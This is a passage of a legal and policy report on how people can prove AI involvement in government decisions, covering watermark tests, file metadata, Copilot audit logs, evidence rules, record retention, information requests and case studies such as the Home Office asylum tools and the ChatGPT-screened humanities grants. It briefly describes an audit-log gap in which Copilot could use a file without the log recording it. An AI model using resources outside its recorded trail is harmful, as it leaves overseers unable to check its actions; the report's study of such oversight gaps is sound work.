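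Studying a model from the outside cannot replace having the watermark key. Desyatirikov tested whether Claude had a watermark by repeatedly asking it to write a number and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark would make the choice of fruit depend on the digits just before it. The published test found no watermark in ten initial set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says that it marks that model's text. One possible explanation is that a watermark can switch off when the model repeats something from the prompt, as it did in this test.

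A redesigned test did find such a dependence in 4,965 usable answers from Fable, but not in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. However, Fable had declined 44 per cent of the requests, more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under the study's rules. An unmarked model from another company also showed a dependence of the same size. An applicant without the key has no realistic way to test one letter if thousands of answers cannot show whether a model has a watermark.

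### What a positive test proves

A positive test is evidence that a particular provider's model produced some of the words. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The watermark also does not contain the user's name, the organisation or the conversation, so the test could not show which officer used the model or what they asked it to do.

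A watermark test cannot show who decided the case. Suppose Claude drafted a letter granting a study permit, and the officer disagreed and changed a few words to make it a refusal. Most of the watermark would survive, so the test would be positive even though the officer rejected the model's suggestion. An officer could also ask a model whether to grant or refuse, follow its answer and write the letter without help. The model would have chosen the outcome, but the letter would contain no watermark.

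The weight of a positive result, like that of a detector's flag, also depends on how common watermarked text is. At the error rates OpenAI published for 200-token passages, if 1 per cent of a department's letters contained watermarked passages, the probability that a model wrote a flagged passage would be about 45 per cent. If 5 per cent did, it would be about 81 per cent.

A stricter threshold would make a positive result much more convincing but would miss more marked text. Knowing how strong the match was would also help a court, but OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark.

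A watermark test would be most valuable against an officer who denies using AI at all. Suppose she swore that she typed every word of a long ruling, and the text scored z = 6 after the expert had removed templates and quotations. Unmarked text would score that high by chance only about once in a billion tests, so she would have to explain how a model's words got into her ruling. If she said instead that she had written the reasons herself and asked Claude to improve the English, the same score would fit her account, and the court would need her original draft or her prompt to check it.

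## File metadata, signed credentials and system logs

If an officer's original draft or prompt survives, it is probably in a file or on a system that her department controls. Office software also records how people use it, and some of these records contain far more information about AI use than others.

### Document properties and version history

A Word file records details such as the author's name, who last saved it and how long it has been open for editing. If a 900-word refusal has a total editing time of three minutes, nobody typed it in that file. The officer may have pasted it from a chatbot, but she may also have copied an older letter or started from a template.

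These properties are easy to misread. The named author may be the person who created the department's template. Editing time can include breaks if the officer left the file open, and it restarts from zero if she copies the text into a new file. Anyone can change the author's name, and Word includes a tool for removing such details before sending a document.

Version history is better evidence. When an office keeps its files on a shared service such as Microsoft's SharePoint, the software saves successive versions with the time and the user's name. The school in *Harris v. Adams* relied partly on such a history. The history of a refusal might show an empty reasons section at 10.14 and a finished 400-word one at 10.15. The officer must have brought that text in from somewhere, though the history would not identify the source. A history in which the reasons grow slowly, with false starts and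 corrections, would support an officer who denies using AI, unless she was retyping an AI answer from her phone.

Applicants rarely receive this metadata. A PDF made from the letter usually keeps the date and the name of the program that created it, but not the editing time or earlier versions. A printed letter has no metadata, and a scan of it has only the scanner's details. Someone who wants the editing history therefore needs the original file.

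### Digital signatures and content credentials

Some authorities sign their decisions electronically. The signing software calculates a hash of the document (the short code described earlier for watermark tests) and locks it with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signer issued the document and that nobody has changed it since. The signature covers the finished document, so it would be equally valid whether the officer or ChatGPT wrote the text.

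The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has extended this idea to a file's history. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, lets the program that makes a file attach signed statements about it, called assertions. The signed package is called a manifest. A drafting tool could include an assertion that a generative model produced the text. Without that assertion, the manifest doesn't show whether AI was used. For example, a department's letter system might truthfully sign an assertion that it created a refusal letter on 3 March, even though the officer had pasted in the reasons from a chatbot a minute earlier.

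Images and PDFs can store a manifest, but plain text has no field for one. C2PA's workaround uses variation selectors, which are invisible characters that normally set which form of the preceding character appears, such as a plain or an emoji heart. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a program can write any data as a string of them. A 4,000-byte manifest would add about 4,000 invisible characters to a letter. According to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, these characters survive copying and pasting. The C2PA specification also allows the manifest to go in a comment block or in a web page's code.

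The invisible characters are fragile evidence. Printing removes them, some software may delete them, and an officer who copies only part of an answer may leave them behind. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) objected that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard's rules. They also expected Microsoft to argue that plain text should fall outside enforcement of the EU's marking duty.

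C2PA also allows a provider to store the manifest in a repository, separately from the text. Someone holding a paper letter would then need a way to find the right manifest, and a match on the exact wording would fail if the officer had changed one word.

### What an assistant's log contains

A log is a system's own record of who used it, when, with what prompt and with what output. In practice these details may be stored in different places. The table uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, as an example. It applies the main fields that Microsoft lists for Copilot's audit records to a refusal letter.

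| Field | What it would show about a refusal |
|---|---|
| User and time | Whose account made the request, and when |
| Host application | Whether the user was in Word, Outlook or a separate chat window |
| Context | The identifier of the file that was open, such as the letter |
| Accessed resources | The files and emails Copilot used for its answer, such as the applicant's employment letter |
| Messages | An identifier for each prompt and each response |
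| Model details | The name, version and publisher of the model |

The messages field in the audit log contains identifiers, not the text of the conversation. Microsoft 365 keeps the text separately in the user's mailbox, where an administrator can search for it. A request for "the audit log" alone could therefore produce proof that a conversation took place but not its content. One Microsoft page describes prompts and responses as captured in the audit log, which could lead a lawyer to expect the full conversation there.

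Copilot's audit records are created automatically if the organisation has auditing switched on. Microsoft keeps them for 180 days by default, though the organisation's licence and settings can change that. If the officer in Adé's case had used Copilot under the default settings in February 2026, the records would have disappeared by the end of August.

The same system covers chatbots that a department builds with Microsoft's tools. A department that builds one on another platform may have to design its own log and decide what to record.

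Even an automatic log can be incomplete. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a gap that Zack Korman reported in August 2025, in which a user could get Copilot to use a SharePoint file without the audit entry properly recording it. Microsoft has since fixed the problem. An entry from before the fix that lists no files is weak evidence that Copilot used none.

### Matching an entry to a decision

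Someone with access to these records could connect them to one refusal in four steps:

1. Identify the officer's account and the period between the opening of the applicant's file and the issue of the letter.
2. Export the officer's Copilot entries for that period.
3. Look for entries whose context is the letter itself, or whose accessed resources include the applicant's documents.
4. Use the message identifiers to find the stored prompt and response, and compare the response with the letter.

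If the officer worked in Word, the file's identifier links the AI conversation to the letter. If she typed the facts into a separate chat window, there may be no identifier to match, and the investigator has to rely on the time of the conversation. Timing is a poor guide when an officer handles dozens of applications a day, unless the stored prompt contains the applicant's details.

How far a match shows AI involvement depends on how much survives.

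| What the records contain | What they support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An entry for the letter, but no stored text | Someone used Copilot on the letter from the officer's account | Any task, from spelling to the choice of outcome |
| An entry listing the applicant's documents | Copilot drew on those documents | Whether the officer also read them |
| A prompt stating the result, and a response that matches the letter | Copilot drafted the reasons | Why the officer chose that result |
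| A prompt asking whether to grant or refuse, and a letter that follows the answer | Copilot proposed the outcome | Whether the officer had already reached the same view |

The stored prompt could settle much of the argument over Adé's letter. If the prompt was a request to summarise her file and the model responded with a list of an electrical technician's duties, the model introduced the error. If the duties were already in the prompt, the officer or an earlier system supplied them.

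No field records whether the officer read the response, but the times can rule out careful reading. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so an officer who issued a 600-word draft 40 seconds after Copilot produced it cannot have read it all. This inference is firmer than the estimate the judge rejected in *Mehrara* because it starts from recorded times. An hour's gap, however, does not show that the officer checked the draft carefully, because the officer could equally have been in a meeting.

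### Tools outside the authority's systems

An officer who pastes the file into a free chatbot on her own phone leaves nothing in the department's logs. Surveys suggest that this is common in government. KPMG's *Half of public servants turn to AI raising risks* (2025) reports that half of the Canadian public servants who used AI at work relied on publicly available tools, while only 22 per cent of public sector organisations had adopted AI. Some departments may allow such tools, so the figure does not measure rule-breaking. In Thomson Reuters' 2026 *Future of Professionals Report*, about 27 per cent of government professionals admitted to using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, compared with 34 per cent of professionals across all industries.

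Neither figure is specific to people who decide cases, and both depend on what respondents were willing to admit. They are still far too high for a department to treat an empty log as proof that nobody used AI.

Supplying an approved AI tool helps only in part. Forrester warns in *Small Purchases, Big Risks* that unapproved use continues even where staff have an approved alternative. It cites an EY survey in which 51 per cent of public-sector employees used an AI tool daily, while 59 per cent of state and local government respondents and 72 per cent of federal ones said that their agency provided a tool.

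An authority can use Microsoft's auditing to record the use of some other companies' AI services by monitoring the network or browser, but it must turn this on and pay per record. This monitoring would not normally cover a personal phone on a mobile network. The AI company may still have the conversation, but the applicant would need to know which company to ask and which account the officer used. The only internal evidence could then be the letter's version history, which would show a block of text added all at once.

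### Getting a log admitted in American and Canadian courts

A party who offers a log in court must show that it is genuine. In US federal courts this usually meant calling a witness who knew the system, but since 2017 a written certificate has been enough. Rule 902(13), quoted in *How two new rules for self-authentication will save you time and money*, covers a record generated by a system that a qualified person certifies "produces an accurate result". This would include a Copilot audit entry. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, such as an officer's Word document. The certifier will typically compare hashes, since matching hashes show that the copy is identical to the original.

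The other side must receive notice and can still dispute the evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules introduced the certificate to spare parties the expense of a live witness, not to settle what a record means. A certified entry proves that the system recorded a conversation at 10.14, but the parties can still argue about whether the letter came from that conversation.

Proposed Rule 707 would make a bare detector score harder to use, but it should matter less for logs. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend the rule yet and to study a revised version. The revision applies to output from systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and it would ordinarily require an expert. A detector makes a prediction, whereas an audit entry only records an event. A stored draft is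 AI output, but a challenger would offer it to show that Copilot wrote those words, so it would not matter whether the words were true or reliable.

Another proposal, to abolish Rule 901(b)(9), could affect logs more. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that a system produces accurate results, and Rule 902(13) takes its test from that rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 *Texas Law Review* essay, discusses whether to abolish the rule on the ground that it confuses a record's authenticity with its reliability. A memo to the committee had warned that abolition could have unintended consequences for "simple machine-generated evidence", which would include most logs.

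In Canada, someone like Adé could rely on the department's log without proving that its computers worked. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a court presumes that an electronic record is sound if the opposing party recorded or stored it, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

### The English presumption that the computer was right

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. If a party shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side must prove that it worked. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer output inadmissible in criminal cases unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the result. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the present presumption replaced the section in 2000, according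 to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted the old rule removed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, which turned out to be faulty. The subpostmasters could challenge the presumption only with evidence about a system they did not control.

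The Ministry of Justice consulted on reform between January and April 2025. It proposed covering evidence that software generates, including plagiarism-detection results, and excluding material that a device merely captures, such as messages and emails. An AI detector's score would presumably count as generated. A stored prompt looks more like a message, and an audit entry could fall into either category.

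In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption that computers work correctly, then withdrew it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Arbuthnot argued that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) show that on 1 May the committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. It left the presumption in place and approved narrower amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. These would promote compliance with existing legislation on business records and on computer output that depends on information from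 a person.

Changes to criminal procedure would do little for people challenging refusals, because judicial review is a civil procedure. Computer Weekly reports that the presumption also applies in civil cases, and Arbuthnot asked the minister whether the civil rules would change too.

For an AI-drafted decision, the presumption helps whichever side relies on the log. An asylum claimant who obtains an entry showing that a caseworker used the Home Office's chat tool does not have to prove that the tool's clock was right. But if the Home Office produces a log with no entry, the claimant has to find evidence of a fault in a system she cannot inspect. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked the minister how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without access to the system, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The claimant can also argue,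 without evidence of a fault, that even a working log may have no entry if the caseworker used a personal phone.

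## Keeping and obtaining the records: retention rules, information requests and court orders

Prompts, responses and drafts can show what a model contributed to a decision, but only if they still exist when someone asks for them. Most governments apply their general rules on official records to chatbot conversations. Under those rules, an official can often lawfully delete an AI draft before the person affected has had time to challenge the decision.

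### American rules on prompts and drafts

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sent agencies a memo dated 21 August 2026 on AI records, according to GovExec's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Under NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, which is information that an agency must preserve. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as whether staff relied on it to make a decision, shared it with colleagues or stored it in an agency system.

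A prompt is probably a record if it is saved in an agency system and staff use it for more than their own convenience, while a rough draft that nobody circulates or relies on probably is not. A conversation that exists only on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude may not be an agency record.

Suppose an American immigration officer asks a chatbot to draft a denial and pastes the answer into a letter. The letter is a record, and the chatbot's draft probably is too if the officer saved it in an agency system. But NARA lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records, those used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. The agency could lawfully delete the draft on the day the letter went out. It could also delete the prompt, which is the best evidence of whether the outcome came from the officer or the model.

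Logs have little more protection. An agency can keep an audit trail of everything its staff do with AI without it counting as a record. The trail would become a record if, for example, the security department captured it to investigate an employee. NARA leaves most of these judgements to each agency, and its memo does not cover the separate duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

The memo does include one example of a stricter approach. An agency may require staff who answer information requests to save any prompts they used to search for documents, because it may have to prove in court how it searched. The same reasoning would support keeping the prompts used to draft a denial. Some local governments already go further. King County, Washington, for example, treats prompts and results as public records whenever they relate to county business.

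### Britain and Australia

In Britain, AI records fall under a general code for public authorities, DCMS's *Code of Practice on the management of records* (2021), and the UK National Archives issues guidance to go with it. The code predates ChatGPT, but a technology minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that it covers language models (Clark, 2025, *Public Sector*). The minister added that whether departments keep the information, and for how long, varies with the technology.

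Under the code, authorities should keep information for as long as it has value, including for accountability or to protect legal rights, particularly where they have a duty of care towards vulnerable people. An asylum claimant could argue that this covers an AI summary that a caseworker relied on. But the code also allows staff to destroy "ephemeral material" routinely, and each authority writes its own schedule. An authority must be able to explain why it no longer holds information, and can do so by pointing to its deletion policy.

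Retention periods can be very short. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's information laws, deletes its own staff's Copilot prompts and responses after seven days, according to its *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. There is a good reason for this, since data protection law requires authorities to destroy personal data they no longer need, and a prompt about an applicant contains a lot of it. Under a seven-day policy, a freedom-of-information request has to arrive within a week of the conversation to obtain the record. Authorities normally have 20 working days to answer, and once the request has arrived, destroying the record to prevent its release is a criminal offence.

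Australia's rules cover decisions in more detail. Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, updated in September 2026, federal agencies must keep AI outputs that staff rely on as evidence of a recommendation or decision. They must also keep the prompts where these are needed to show how someone reached the decision. At the state level, the record should include confirmation that AI generated it, the software used and the prompts, according to the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping*.

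However, the Australian archives regard chat logs as mostly low in value and encourage agencies to purge them regularly. The official has to copy any important exchange into the records system before then. Preserving the evidence therefore depends largely on the person who used the AI, and an officer who broke a ban on using it would have good reason not to save it. Where an agency builds AI into its case-handling system, the archives expect it to keep more, possibly including individual outputs, instructions and audit logs.

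### The EU AI Act's logging duty

The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, assessing eligibility for public benefits, and helping judges research and interpret facts and law.

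A drafting aid may still fall outside the duty. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished or does preparatory work. A provider could argue that a program that turns an officer's conclusion into a polished letter only improves finished work. It could also argue that a tool that summarises interviews is preparatory, although a caseworker may rely on the summary instead of the transcript. The provider makes the first assessment itself.

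The rules do not suit general chatbots well. An authority that officially adopted ChatGPT to examine asylum claims might take on a provider's duties, but if an officer used it privately, the authority would have no log to keep.

The Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but it does not clearly require the full text of every prompt and draft. The logging duty does not yet apply to the uses listed above, because the Digital Omnibus postponed it until December 2027.

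### Police reports in California

California has a much more specific rule for police reports, which prosecutors and judges rely on when making official decisions. Under Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, a report that AI wrote in whole or in part must say so and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm they reviewed it. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. They must also keep an audit trail showing who used the program and which video or audio it used.

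A defence lawyer who obtains both the first draft and the final report can compare them. Suppose the final report states that a suspect "reached for his waistband", and the body-camera footage is unclear. If the phrase is in the first draft, the program introduced it and the officer adopted it; otherwise, the officer added it.

Draft One, a product from Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, generates a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer then edits and signs it. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not store the original draft, so nobody could tell which sentences in an edited report had come from the program. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors.

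Senate Bill 524 would not stop a department that drafts refusal letters from reasoning in the same way, because the law covers only law enforcement agencies. A Californian who is refused a benefit therefore has no equivalent right to the first draft.

### Requests for ministers' chatbot histories

If an authority has kept its chatbot records, outsiders in many countries can request them under freedom-of-information law. The principle predates ChatGPT. In 2017 the Irish prime minister's office released WhatsApp messages to the broadcaster RTÉ, according to johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts*.

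In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the Freedom of Information Act covers the AI prompts staff write for work and the answers they receive. If a tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority must search the tool. It cannot withhold an answer merely because the AI got something wrong. The ICO announced this advice in May in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) and stressed that the advice does not change the law.

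The best-known request succeeded before that advice existed. In March 2025 *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on.

Others then made similar requests. On 14 March someone asked Kyle's department for the chatbot prompts and answers of four other ministers. DSIT (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, confirmed that it held the material but refused to release it, saying that the work would place a "grossly oppressive burden" on its resources. Some of its explanation did not fit the request. It complained that its searches had returned material unrelated to Kyle's history, although Kyle was not one of the four ministers. It also suggested narrowing a part of the request about an email, although there was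 no such part. The text looks reused from another reply, although a reader might suspect that a chatbot wrote it.

DSIT's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025) shows that a wider request in April, for records of any minister's conversations with chatbots, also failed. A request about one official's use of Copilot on one day would be much harder to refuse as too burdensome.

The Freedom of Information Act is not suited to obtaining an applicant's own file, because it exempts the requester's personal data. A claimant who wants the AI summary of her interview must use her data protection right to a copy of her personal data, which the Home Office can limit where disclosure would harm immigration control. Freedom-of-information requests are better suited to finding out how a system works.

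### The investigation of the Home Office asylum tools

Open Rights Group used parliamentary questions and information requests to investigate two Home Office tools over six months, and published its findings on 12 October 2026. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview. Asylum Policy Search is a chat interface that caseworkers use to consult country information. Between March and August 2026 two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy of Labour and Carla Denyer of the Green Party, put eleven written questions to ministers. Open Rights Group combined the answers with two ministerial letters and six responses to information requests. Illingworth counts ten requests and reports that the Home Office refused five because answering would cost too much.

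Replying in *Asylum* on 28 April, the responsible Home Office minister said that the department logs all questions put to "the tool" and can audit them (Norris, 2026). He appears to have meant the policy search tool, since by his account the summarisation tool was not yet in operation. His answer is especially useful to anyone challenging a refusal. In the Moroccan asylum case, for example, such a log could show whether the search tool supplied the non-existent country note.

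The Home Office refused to release the prompts for the summarisation tool. The prompts matter because they influence what a summary leaves out. An instruction to highlight inconsistencies, for example, could make every claimant look less credible. The department also withheld information about staff training and testing, and released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out. *Asylum* (Tapp, 2026), another minister's answer, shows that in April the department had not decided whether to publish them.

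The investigation did obtain results from the department's own checks on the summaries.

| Check | Summaries examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, before caseworkers saw the summaries | All | 9% inaccurate or incomplete, and removed |
| First review, April to July 2026 | 203 | 139 passed and 45 failed (22%) |
| Second review of those that failed or were flagged | 56 | 30 failed again (15% of the 203) |

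The published results do not account for the other 19 summaries in the first review. If the reviewers chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate at that stage was probably between 16 and 28 per cent.

Open Rights Group concluded that the error rate had risen since the pilot, but the two checks used different tests. The Home Office's *Asylum*, another written answer, says that technical specialists in the pilot looked for inaccurate or missing information. In the later sampling, a summary failed if reviewers found it unhelpful for getting an overview of the case or scored it 2 or lower for consistency. Illingworth points out that reviewers also scored whether the summary had left out the most important facts, but that a poor score on this could not make it fail. The later test therefore seems more lenient about omissions, yet the failure rate was still higher.

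The claim that the department checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries is less certain. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the figure comes from dividing the 203 checks by an estimated 70,000 cases processed between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many of those cases had a summary. If only 10,000 did, it checked about 2 per cent. Either way, the great majority of summaries reached caseworkers without the check that every summary received in the pilot.

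Other safeguards were also weak. The department's monthly quality check looks at whether caseworkers read all the evidence, but not whether the summary is right. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Norris said in April that experts were still testing the policy search tool, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing had ended.

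The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot also found that caseworkers with summaries got through interview transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average. They probably saved some of that time by reading the summary instead of parts of the transcript, although ministers maintain that caseworkers still read every document. The policy search tool saved about 37 minutes a case, 25 of them while caseworkers were writing the decision.

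Open Rights Group says the tools are used in every asylum decision. If so, any claimant refused after the rollout could show some AI involvement from the date of the refusal alone. But giving every caseworker a tool does not prove that each one used it on every file, so a claimant would still need the log to prove that it was used in her case.

An official inspector might get further than people making information requests. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the coming year. The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy. Further information requests may not add much. Open Rights Group's *AI being embedded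 across immigration system in 'near total secrecy'*, published two weeks after the first report, complains that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse or redact information.

### The prompts behind the cancelled humanities grants

A US lawsuit went further than any of these requests and revealed the prompts. In 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, museums and documentaries, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes how two young staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT. They asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and told it to begin with "Yes." or "No." and answer in fewer than 120 characters.

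The American Council of Learned Societies sued the government, which did not at first hand over the material showing its use of ChatGPT. Sidley's *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense* recounts that when the government did produce the records, the federal court in Manhattan found that they confirmed earlier "misrepresentations" to the court, and that the government had not made a good-faith search for relevant documents.

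The plaintiffs could use discovery, the stage of an American civil case in which each side must give the other relevant documents, and sworn testimony from the staff involved. Someone challenging an ordinary agency decision seldom gets either, because the court usually reviews only the file the agency compiled.

On 7 May 2026 the court ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial. It held that cancelling grants because of their connection to disfavoured ideas violated the First Amendment, and that cancelling them because they referred to a particular race or gender violated the guarantee of equal protection. The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. The court replied that the government had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so the classifications were its own.

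The records also showed that the staff had contributed little. They had not looked at the grant applications, and the court found "not a scintilla of evidence" that they had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons. ChatGPT had flagged a whaling museum's project because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. Its whole explanation for flagging a study of the plastics industry was "#DEI". The court noted that there was no example of anyone disagreeing with one of ChatGPT's explanations and deciding differently.

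That last point is much stronger evidence across many decisions than in one. An officer who agrees with a model about a single visa may have reached the same view independently. When officials accept every answer a model gives on hundreds of grants, including some absurd ones, it is hard to believe that anyone was checking. But the cancellations would have been unconstitutional even if officials had applied the same criterion without ChatGPT, and the prompts mattered mainly because they recorded that criterion so plainly.

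### Two American judges and a senator

Parties cannot use discovery to obtain a judge's drafts or prompts, and two federal judges disclosed AI use only after a senator asked them about it.

On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate's court then removed the order from the docket, the official record of the case, and replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date. It gave no explanation, called the errors "clerical"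 and refused a request to restore the original.

Anyone who checked the docket after that would have found no sign of the most striking errors. The original survived in the court file because the state's lawyers had attached a copy as an exhibit to a later motion.

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals likewise withdrew a faulty decision, in a securities case, after the parties complained. In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft that had reached the docket without the usual review. Neals blamed a law student intern who had used ChatGPT without permission. According to Heise's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments*, both judges said they had removed the decisions so that nobody would cite them as precedents.

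These letters establish that someone used AI in both chambers. Their only evidence of how much it contributed is the judges' own account, and each judge had an interest in describing the use as limited and the fault as someone else's.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, ruled on Wingate's case on 22 October 2026, fifteen months after the first order. It set aside the longer-lasting injunction that had followed that order and sent the case to a different judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". The corrected version of the first order still cited a case that does not exist, a citation that a local news site had questioned in July 2025. The appeals court also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. It relied on his own letter to explain how the errors arose, and imposed no sanction. One of the three judges joined only the paragraph ordering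 the result.

The appeals judges wrote that they were "lucky" to have the copy in the exhibit. A party who receives a suspicious ruling should therefore download it at once and, if possible, file a copy with the next motion.

### The police officer's Copilot prompt

An English police officer asked Copilot to prepare a victim's statement that would make a judge "weep when reading". Bot Mutiny reports that the officer no longer has frontline duties. The press accounts do not explain how the prompt came to light. Criminal defendants have a route to such records that visa applicants lack, because English police must keep material relevant to an investigation and prosecutors must disclose anything that could reasonably help the defence.

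Judges can also examine the chatbot records of lawyers who appear before them. In another English case from 2026, the insolvency judge Mark Mullen read the chat logs of a junior solicitor who had relied on a quotation from a fictitious statute. The logs showed that the tool had produced "nonsense". Judges have no comparable practice for the chatbot records of officials whose decisions are challenged.

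### Cost, delay and reach

The table compares the main routes by what they cost, how long they took and what they produced in these cases.

| Route | Cost to the person affected | Delay | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information request | Usually free | 20 working days for a British reply; six months for the whole asylum investigation | One minister's prompts and the results of the summary checks, but not the summarisation prompts |
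| Written parliamentary question | Free, but an MP must ask it | About a week for the answers from Norris and Tapp | Confirmation that the Home Office keeps logs |
| Lawsuit with discovery | High | About a year in the grants case | Prompts, answers and sworn testimony |
| Letter from a senator | Free, but few people can arrange one | Weeks | The judges' own accounts of AI use |

Information obtained outside court can help a party get a court order for disclosure. A court that would reject a general demand for AI records as speculative might take a request for a log more seriously if a minister had already confirmed that the log exists. Norris's answer gives asylum claimants that starting point, whereas the applicants in *Mehrara* had to ask for an officer's notes without being able to say what the notes would show.

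Delay is the greater danger, because a lawsuit usually begins after the shortest retention periods have ended. Someone who suspects that AI drafted a refusal should write to the authority within days, identify the refusal letter and the officer if possible, and ask it to keep the prompts, responses, drafts and logs. If the authority's system deletes conversations after seven days, as the ICO's does, even a request sent that quickly may arrive too late to save the earliest drafts. Copilot's audit entries would probably still exist, because they are kept much longer by default.

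## Duties to disclose AI use, and how far they are obeyed

Logs and drafts can show what a model contributed, but few people who receive a refusal can track them down before they are lost. A disclosure mandate, a legal rule or binding policy that requires an authority to say it used AI, could spare them the search. Adé knew that generative AI was used in her case only because IRCC put a disclaimer on her letter.

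The usefulness of a disclosure duty depends on what triggers it, whom the authority must tell, what it must tell them, and what happens if it fails to do so.

### Rules for public authorities

| Rule | Trigger | Who learns of it | What the authority must say | If it says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Publishing AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, without human review and editorial responsibility | Readers | That AI generated or altered the text | Possible fine |
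| EU AI Act, Article 26(11), from December 2027 | Using a high-risk system to make a decision about a person or help make it | The person concerned | That it uses the system | Possible fine |
| France, administrative code and data protection law | Basing an individual decision on algorithmic processing | The person concerned, in the decision | The purpose of the processing and the right to ask for details | The decision is void, if fully automated |
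| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Using a system that assists or replaces an official's judgement | Applicants, through the department's usual channels | That a system makes the decision wholly or partly, and afterwards how and why | Measures against the department |
| Kentucky, Senate Bill 4 (2025) | Using AI to make a decision, to inform one or to produce material for the public | The public | A clear and conspicuous disclaimer | No stated effect on the decision |
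| Britain, Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Using a tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or deals with the public directly | Anyone who reads the register | What the tool does, why, and how people oversee it | No legal penalty |

Only the French rule voids a decision for lack of notice. Since July 2020 this has applied to fully automated decisions, and the person affected does not have to show that the algorithm made a mistake. Authorities must include the notice in any individual decision they base on algorithmic processing, even if it is not fully automated. The recipient can then ask how and how much the processing contributed to the decision, what data it used, and how it weighted them. This information would answer most of Adé's questions.

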